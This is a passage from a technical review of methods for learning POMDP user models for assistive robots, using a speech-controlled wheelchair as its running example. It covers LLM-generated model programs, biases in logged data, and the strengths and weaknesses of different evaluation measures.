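The large gain over plain EM described earlier, from a test with three records of five steps, shrank when there were more data. With ten noisy records, the error in the transition model was 0.26 with the expert's rules and 0.29 without. The rules also made the observation model slightly worse for one of the three states. The rules act as a prior, so they should matter less as evidence accumulates, but the smaller gain also means that the result in the first test came mostly from the rules.

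Mistakes in the rules carry over into the learned model. Locatelli and colleagues also point out that if two states produce similar observations, a rule meant for healthy patients will partly apply to sick ones and distort their transitions. On the wheelchair, a rule about users who say "left" would also affect users who said "right" but were misheard by the recogniser. If $\lambda$ is too large, all the patients can end up in a single state.

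A second test applied the method to myasthenia gravis, a rare disease that weakens the muscles. The learned model had a mild state and a severe one, and treatment with the drug ravulizumab reduced the probability of staying in the severe state from 81% to 64%. Locatelli and colleagues point out that this agrees with clinical evidence. However, they simulated the 40 patient records with the same fuzzy rules that supplied the pseudo-counts, so the model used the expert's knowledge twice and no data from real patients. The test shows that the method can translate an expert's rules into a POMDP, which is useful, but a doctor should not treat the agreement between the simulated data and the prior as confirmation of either.

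### Language models as a source of structure

*LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to write the rules that would otherwise take an expert's time. The system, POMDP Coder, gives the language model ten demonstrations and a description of the possible states, actions and observations. The language model then writes four short programs, for the starting state, transitions, observations and rewards. POMDP Coder runs these programs on the demonstrations, sends the language model the cases they fail to explain, and has it revise the programs.

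Curtis and colleagues tested this on a real four-legged Spot robot with an arm, which had to find an apple and pick it up. Given ten demonstrations recorded with a keyboard, the language model wrote a program that modelled the apple as being on top of a particular kind of furniture. This made the search more efficient than assuming that the apple could be anywhere, although the robot still succeeded with that simpler assumption in all ten runs in a small room and eight out of ten in a large lobby. Counting where the apple had been would not have generalised in the same way, because a table of counts cannot represent a relation such as "on a cabinet".

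The system learns structure much better than it learns probabilities. It scores a program by its coverage, the share of recorded events to which the program gives a nonzero probability. For the two-direction chair, a recogniser that is right 55% of the time and one that is right 99% of the time can both return "left" or "right" for either wish. Both cover every possible recording, so they get the same score. Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that coverage favours distributions that are too broad.

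POMDP Coder also needs the true states after each episode. The apple's position was obvious once the robot had found it, but nobody can look up afterwards what a wheelchair user wanted. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its system, Pinductor, uses only actions, observations, rewards and whether the episode has ended. It tracks a belief with each candidate model and scores the model by how well the belief predicts the next observation.

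All the tests were simulated games and puzzles, so this is not a human-robot study either. Pinductor had ten demonstrations, chosen to cover the informative parts of each task, and could then improve its model over three episodes of its own. It did about as well as POMDP Coder in most of the tests, including an easy version of Minesweeper, where both won 67% of games. It also roughly matched DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that had the same demonstrations and a thousand episodes. A model based on counting did much worse on nearly every task.

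The language model's first attempt was seldom good enough. On two navigation tasks, models from a single request led to wins 8% and 5% of the time, compared with 83% and 80% after the full cycle of scoring and repair. Results also varied between attempts. When Six and colleagues sent the same request 50 times for a task with stacked blocks, 36% of the replies contained an exactly correct model. Performance also fell when they withheld the meaning of the task, which suggests that much of the model comes from the language model's prior knowledge.

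That knowledge would help a wheelchair with anything that is true of most users. A language model could probably guess that "turn left" and "turn right" are easy to confuse and that a question doesn't change what the user wants. It has no way of knowing how well this microphone picks up this person's accent. Pinductor wouldn't necessarily learn it from the recordings, either. It allows for errors by giving an observation $o$ a probability that falls with its distance $d$ from the predicted observation $\hat o$:

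$$O(o \mid s,a) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(\hat o, o)}{\kappa}\right)$$

The designers choose the distance and the tolerance $\kappa$. Suppose the language model writes a program in which the recogniser always returns the user's true wish. If the distance between "left" and "right" is 1 and $\kappa$ is 1, the chair's model will set the recogniser's accuracy at 73%, whatever the recordings contain. A sensible way to combine the methods would be to take the structure from the language model and estimate the few remaining numbers from the data.

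### What the log never recorded

A prior can stand in for missing data, but the learner can't use the log to check that prior. Suppose the recordings come from a wheelchair that always asks "Where do you want to go?" and never "Do you want to go left?". The recordings then don't change the learner's prior over the probability that the wheelchair correctly hears an answer to the second question. If that prior is uniform, its standard deviation stays at 0.29 no matter how many dialogues are recorded. Asking the second question ten times and hearing the answer correctly nine times would reduce it to 0.10.

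Adding one to every count, as Chinaei and Chaib-draa did with their dialogue corpora, hides the fact that data is missing, and a planner may choose an untried action because its invented effect has a high estimated reward. A more cautious planner avoids actions that aren't in the log, but then the robot can never learn whether one of them is better.

The log can also mislead a learner about actions it does contain, because the dialogue manager's choice of action depended on the situation. Suppose half of all commands are clear and recognized with 95% accuracy, and half are noisy and recognized with 65% accuracy. The manager can distinguish them and asks for a repeat only when a command is noisy. In the recorded pairs, the two hearings agree 54.5% of the time, which implies an accuracy of 65%. A learner that applied this figure to every command would make the chair ask far too many questions,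 since the true average is 80%.

Recorded users also can't react to a new policy. For example, a log might show a user saying "left", the chair asking again, the user repeating "left", and the chair turning. A new policy might turn after the first "left". If we test it by replaying the log, the second "left" arrives when the chair has already turned. The chair treats it as a new command and may turn left again. A real user would have said something else, or nothing, after the first turn, but the log contains only the user's reply to the old policy's question.

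The language-model experiments had similar problems. When Curtis and colleagues limited their system to the demonstrations, its simulated agent walked into lava because no demonstration had shown that lava was deadly. An agent with no demonstrations rarely discovered by chance that a key opens a door, so it never learned what keys do. In Six and colleagues' block-stacking task, the demonstrations didn't show what a gripper does at the end of the row, so the language model had to guess, and the three extra episodes did not reliably correct a wrong guess. Pinductor won 60% of the time on this task, while POMDP Coder, which had access to the hidden states, always won.

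Designers can reduce the problem while they are still recording. In the sessions used to build the simulated user, Lison made the robot misunderstand people on purpose to find out how they respond to mistakes. If the wizard had made no mistakes, the data would have had no examples of a user saying "no, please move backward". Designers can also have the dialogue manager occasionally choose at random. If a wheelchair with 29 actions did this for 5% of 1,000 decisions, it would try each action fewer than two extra times on average, and some of those tries would take the passenger the wrong way. Limiting the random choices to the four kinds of question would be safer and would give about 12 extra examples of each.

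Unlike a recording, a simulated user can react to a new policy, but its reactions to anything outside the recordings are the designer's guesses. Many robots that start from a few demonstrations therefore keep learning while in use. The agents in *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret* (2026), for example, have only five expert demonstrations per task but also learn from live interaction.

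### Fixed data and live questions

A robot that can query its user doesn't need data about everything. With the method of Doshi-Velez and colleagues, the robot asks only when the expected loss from every action is too high, so the answers concern decisions it actually faces. It can also ask about situations that no log contains. Most of the data in a fixed log, by contrast, may concern decisions that were never in doubt, such as many recordings of "stop" that do little to help a wheelchair that confuses "left" and "right".

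Queries, too, leave gaps in what the chair learns. If the user answers "ask me whether I want to go left", the chair learns that this is a good question to ask, but not how accurately it will recognize the reply. It has to ask the question to learn that. Each query also uses up some of the user's patience, whereas going through a log requires no effort from the user.

It therefore makes sense to learn what we can from the log and save the queries for what it leaves open, but we must count the log only once. Suppose we use the ten commands from the first example, eight of them heard correctly, as the prior for a new user with a different accent. The recogniser then gets six of this user's first ten commands right. The estimated accuracy is now 0.68 if the old data counted once, but 0.78 if they counted ten times. In the second case, the estimate also has so little uncertainty that the chair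 assigns little value to asking.

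## How the learned models are evaluated

Once a robot has learned a model, its designers need to know how good the model is. In a simulation they can compare it with the true one, but nobody can look up a real user's reward function. The experiments in the earlier sections relied mainly on seven measures:

| Measure | What it needs | What it detects | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy agreement | An oracle that names an action at every step | Decisions that differ from the oracle's | Common, easy decisions dominate the score |
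| Return | The true model, or users who score every action | Mistakes that matter under one reward function | It varies widely between dialogues |
| Distance between beliefs | The true model, with the same states | Errors about what the user wants | A large error may change no decision |
| Distance between parameters | The true parameters, with the same states | Which part of the model is wrong | Parameters that never matter count as much as the rest |
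| Prediction of held-out observations | Recordings only | A poor fit to what users say | A wrong model can predict just as well |
| Number of queries | A log of the robot's questions | The burden on the user | An overconfident robot also asks little |
| Tests with people | Participants and a working robot | Problems that the designers left out of the model | Samples are small and the robot is a novelty |

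### Why rewards are seldom compared directly

The list doesn't include the distance between the learned rewards and the true ones. As Atrash and Pineau recognised, rescaling the rewards doesn't change any decisions, but it would appear as a large error in an entry-by-entry comparison.

Adding a constant to every reward is also harmless, but only if the decisions go on forever. Suppose the process ended with the chair's first turn and the constant were 2. The reward for a question would be +1, so with a discount factor of 0.95, asking forever would be worth 20, while a correct turn would be worth only 12. The chair would therefore keep asking and never move.

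Putting both reward functions on the same scale doesn't solve the problem. If the reward is 10 for a correct turn and −100 for a wrong one, the chair should wait for a lead of two whether the reward for a question is −1 or −20. But if the reward for a question is +1, the chair should wait for a larger lead. So a difference of 19 in that reward can leave the policy unchanged, while a difference of 2 can change it.

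### What policy agreement hides

If an oracle asks a question on 900 of 1,000 steps, a model that always asks agrees with it 90% of the time but never completes a task. Atrash and Pineau meant their frequency correction to prevent this, but their test still weights every step equally.

An easy safeguard is to report the score of the best single action, repeated at every step. In the wheelchair's reward-learning experiment, the graph of agreement with the oracle runs from 80 to 160 matches per 1,000 steps. When students used the chair, it needed 1.82 commands per task on average, so about 45% of its actions were questions. If the oracle asked about as often and mostly asked the same question, a model that always asked that question would have scored higher than the learned models.

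The score also averages over the 20 sampled models, which makes it hard to interpret. Agreement is 70% if 14 models match the oracle on every step and the other six never do, and a majority vote would then always be right. Agreement is also 70% if all 20 models match the oracle only on the same 70% of steps, but a majority vote would then be wrong 30% of the time.

We could instead calculate agreement separately for each type of action and average them, or add up the expected return lost from each disagreement. The table applies these scores to two bad policies for the two-direction chair, with the original rewards and a discount factor of 0.95. The oracle waits for a lead of two and has a return of 19.4.

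| Score | Always asks | Turns after one hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 73% | 64% |
| Agreement averaged over the three actions | 33% | 83% |
| Loss per 1,000 steps of the oracle's dialogues | 190 | 3,480 |
| Return when the policy acts by itself | −20 | −74 |

Averaging by action type shows that the policy that always asks is poor, but it makes the hasty policy look good, even though that policy has the lowest return. The loss ranks the two correctly because turning too early loses 9.5 each time, while one unnecessary question loses only 0.7. But the loss makes constant asking look almost harmless because the oracle chooses every action in this test, so the chair turns on schedule and the delays never add up. Their full effect appears only when the learned policy acts by itself.

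Calculating the loss took too much computation for Doshi-Velez and colleagues to use it during learning, but a designer has to solve the true model only once for evaluation.

### When return and accuracy disagree

Return measures what the designers ultimately care about, but it is noisy. In the two-direction chair, the reward for a turn is usually 10, but it is −100 for about 3% of turns, so the standard deviation is about 19. To detect a difference of 2 in mean reward per turn between two models at two standard errors, we would need about 700 turns with each model.

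A median is steadier but doesn't reflect rare, large losses. The median turn earns 10 whether the chair is wrong 3% of the time or 30%. In a simulation with four possible kinds of user, Doshi and Roy found similar median rewards with and without policy queries, but the dialogue manager made far fewer heavily penalized mistakes when it could use them. The difference was visible in a plot of the whole distribution.

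Png and colleagues also measured the distance between the true belief and the robot's belief:

$$\sum_s \left| b(s) - \hat b(s) \right|$$

The distance between the true belief and the chair's belief doesn't measure whether the error affects a decision. If the true belief in left is 0.5 and the chair's is 0.8, the distance is 0.6, but the chair should ask under either belief. If the true belief is 0.85 and the chair's is 0.97, the distance is only 0.24, but the chair turns when it should have asked.

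The distance between parameters adds up the errors in the observation probabilities in the same way. It helps designers find which part of a model is wrong, but it predicts performance poorly. In the handwashing task, random observation probabilities led to as much reward as the correct ones, and in the tourist-information task based on SACTI-1, the search that learned the most accurate probabilities led to slightly less reward than the others.

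When the learner has to discover the states, the distance also depends on their order. If it learns the two-direction chair perfectly but lists "wants right" first, all four observation probabilities are off by 0.7, although only the labels are wrong. A designer has to match the learned states to the true ones before computing the distance.

### Counting the queries

A robot may make fewer queries because it has learned, because it has become overconfident or, as in Doshi's tests, because the penalty for a query has increased. The number of queries is therefore useful only alongside a measure of mistakes.

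Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe a way to check in advance whether a given number of further interactions would make queries rare. The method adds that many imaginary counts to the model, spread so as to leave as much uncertainty as possible, then samples beliefs at random and checks how many would still trigger a query. Their formula requires more than 160,000 sampled beliefs to show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of all beliefs would trigger one. They intend the method for analysis, not for use on a robot. It samples all beliefs equally, while real dialogues keep returning to a few of them.

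### Learning a POMDP without knowing its states

Prediction of held-out observations is the only measure in the first table that doesn't require an oracle, the true model, or new sessions with people. A January 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues is a good test of how far to trust this measure. Their agent knows which actions it can take and what it can observe, but not what the hidden states are or how many there are. It acts at random for a long time and tries to infer the rest from the record.

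The method starts with a Hankel matrix, a table with a row for each short sequence of past actions and observations and a column for each short future sequence. Each entry is the probability of all those observations, given the actions. For two questions in a row, part of the two-direction chair's table looks like this:

| | Second answer "left" | Second answer "right" |
|---|---|---|
| First answer "left" | 0.3725 | 0.1275 |
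| First answer "right" | 0.1275 | 0.3725 |

Neither of the two rows is a multiple of the other, so there must be at least two hidden states. If the recogniser guessed at random, every entry would be 0.25, the rows would be identical, and one hidden state would explain them. Under the paper's assumptions, the number of hidden states equals the rank of the full matrix, which is its number of linearly independent rows.

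Factoring the matrix gives a predictive state representation (PSR), a model that predicts future observations without describing the hidden states. It contains one matrix for each action $a$ and observation $o$:

$$M^{ao} = P\,O^{ao}\,T^{a}\,P^{-1}$$

Here $T^a$ holds the transition probabilities, and $O^{ao}$ is a diagonal matrix with the probability of $o$ in each state. The unknown matrix $P$ mixes the states together. The method finds it in three steps:

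1. Add up $M^{ao}$ over all observations. The observation probabilities add up to 1, which leaves $P\,T^a P^{-1}$.
2. If this sum has an inverse, multiply $M^{ao}$ by it. The result is $P\,O^{ao} P^{-1}$, whose eigenvalues are the observation probabilities.
3. Combine these matrices for all suitable actions and observations, using random weights. The eigenvectors of the combination reveal $P$.

In the two-direction chair, step 2 works for asking because asking leaves the user's wish unchanged. The eigenvalues for "left" are 0.85 and 0.15. Step 2 fails for a turn because the user then forms a new wish, which carries no information about the old one.

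The random weights in step 3 let the method use all the suitable actions together. Two states get the same eigenvalue only if they have the same observation probabilities for every suitable action. Earlier methods of this kind needed each action to distinguish all the states by itself, which ruled out even the tiger problem. If some states still look alike, the new method recovers only the transitions between groups of similar states.

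Shaw and colleagues tested the method on the tiger problem, a small maze, and a line of three or four positions, with 100 runs each. The method's estimates approached the true probabilities with more data. The wrong models that expectation-maximization converged to still predicted future observations correctly, so they would have passed a test on held-out observations.

When the agent recorded its rewards along with its observations, a planner earned about as much on the original task with the PSR, which has no explicit states, as with the learned POMDP or the true model, so return on that task wasn't a stricter test.

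The method is not ready for use on a wheelchair. It requires an agent that acts at random, which is unacceptable with a passenger aboard, and the Hankel matrix grows very quickly with the length of the histories. In a maze with 14 states, Shaw and colleagues didn't recover the right number of states with any of the settings they tried, even after ten million interactions.

### Giving the model a new reward

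Shaw and colleagues then gave the agent a goal that was not part of its training. In two simulated hallways with three positions, it had to stay in the middle, where its observations were ambiguous. They compared two rewards, one for the observations typical of the middle and one for the middle state itself, which they identified in the learned model.

In the first hallway, trying to move left from the middle usually produced the observation "left end", and trying to move right usually produced "right end". This combination identified the middle, so rewarding observations worked well. Rewarding the state did poorly at first because the transition estimates needed more data.

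In the middle of the second hallway, both actions produced either observation with equal probability. An agent that didn't know its position would expect the same mixture, so a planner that rewarded observations couldn't distinguish being in the middle from being lost, and it kept resetting its position unnecessarily. Rewarding the state led to the right behaviour once the transition estimates were good enough. A PSR could not have used this approach because it has no state to reward.

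A wheelchair needs the same flexibility because its user's wishes can change. Suppose the chair has learned an accuracy of 95% for its recogniser, but the true accuracy is 85%. With the original rewards, both figures lead to the policy of waiting for a lead of two, so the chair takes the same action as the oracle at every step and earns the full return of 19.4.

The user then moves to a home with a staircase, and the penalty for a wrong turn rises from 100 to 500. A chair whose model has the correct accuracy would now wait for a lead of three and get a return of about 8.6. The chair whose model assumes 95% accuracy still turns at a lead of two, and its return falls to about −43. Neither agreement nor return under the old rewards could have revealed the error. Testing a learned model in simulation with several reward functions not used in its training takes little extra work.

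### A POMDP in place of the user

In most of these experiments, the oracle is a POMDP. Atrash and Pineau say that users would give the answers in a deployed system, but that a model lets them repeat simulations quickly. That is a good reason to start with a model, which also allows researchers to compare two algorithms under identical conditions. In addition, an algorithm that fails with perfect answers is unlikely to succeed with imperfect ones.

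A handcrafted oracle usually has the same states and actions as the learner, so the learner can always represent the right answer. A real user may want something that isn't among the chair's 25 tasks. When the prior also comes from the true model, as in both of Atrash and Pineau's experiments, the learner also starts close to the right answer. Rerunning the algorithm with the oracle's answers shuffled would help show how much the oracle contributes. If agreement still rises, the improvement comes from the prior.

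Simulated users also make fewer mistakes than people. Doshi-Velez and colleagues designed their learner to expect the oracle to be wrong 30% of the time, but the oracle in their tests closely approximated the optimal policy. The tests therefore measured the downside of this caution and not how well it protects against real mistakes. Adding random wrong answers would have tested that protection, though not against the repeated mistake of a user who answers based on what they know they want.

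The simulation made learning easier for Doshi and Roy's passive learner in other ways. The simulated user gave exact scores, which Doshi and Roy note real people rarely do. The learner's initial model already had the correct probability, 0.95, that the user would keep the same wish. After each dialogue, the learner also received the user's true wish. Doshi and Roy report that results were only slightly worse when the learner had to infer it.

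People also adapt to a robot, for example by learning which words it understands. Tests on a simulated user with fixed speech would miss the errors this can cause. Suppose the recogniser gets 70% of a user's first 100 commands right and 90% of the next 50. A chair that counts every command equally then estimates the recogniser's accuracy at 77%, and it will ask too many questions for a long time.

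### What a sound test would include

A sound test would use people who provided none of the training data. The wheelchair's success rate varied widely between students, so performance on one person's speech is a poor predictor of performance on another's. Splitting the 263 recorded phrases at random would put the same seven voices in both the training and test data. Training on six people and testing on the seventh, repeated for each person, would avoid this but would give only seven results.

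The prior should come from other users or from a designer who hasn't seen the true model. A flat prior is the strictest choice, but a real product would probably start with a better one.

The test also needs a well-tuned baseline. For the two-direction chair, a fixed rule of waiting for a lead of two is optimal over a wide range of accuracies, so no learner can beat it within that range. Beating a badly chosen rule would prove little. Png and colleagues left out other learning methods because those methods make different assumptions, which would have made the comparison unfair. They could have reduced the unfairness by giving every method the same prior knowledge.

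People should use the robot live, because recorded interactions don't show how they would react to a new policy. They should use it long enough to get used to it and, ideally, for their preferences to change.

| Test | New users | Starting knowledge | Baseline | Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrash and Pineau, observations | None | Based on the true model | SVMs without the same head start | No |
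| Doshi-Velez and colleagues | None | Flat prior | Learner with no information about rewards | No |
| Png and colleagues, wheelchair | None | Wrong values, correct tying | Same planner without learning or without tying | No |
| Doshi and Roy, wheelchair dialogues | Four, probably all from the laboratory | One keyword linked to each state | None | Yes |
| Hussein and colleagues, teaching robot | Four | Demonstrations by six students | Handwritten rewards and two earlier algorithms | Yes |
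| Lison, object-fetching robot | 37 | Handwritten rules and recorded sessions | Flowchart and a model without rules | Yes |
| Nikolaidis and colleagues, box refinishing | 36 | Demonstrations by 15 other people | Types and rewards adjusted by an expert | Yes |

The last two tests come closest to meeting all four requirements. Both compared the learned model with a handwritten alternative while people used the robot, and participants noticed a difference in both. But Lison's dialogues lasted only five to seven minutes on average, and each box took less than two minutes, so neither test could show how well the models would work for a user whose habits or wishes changed over several months.
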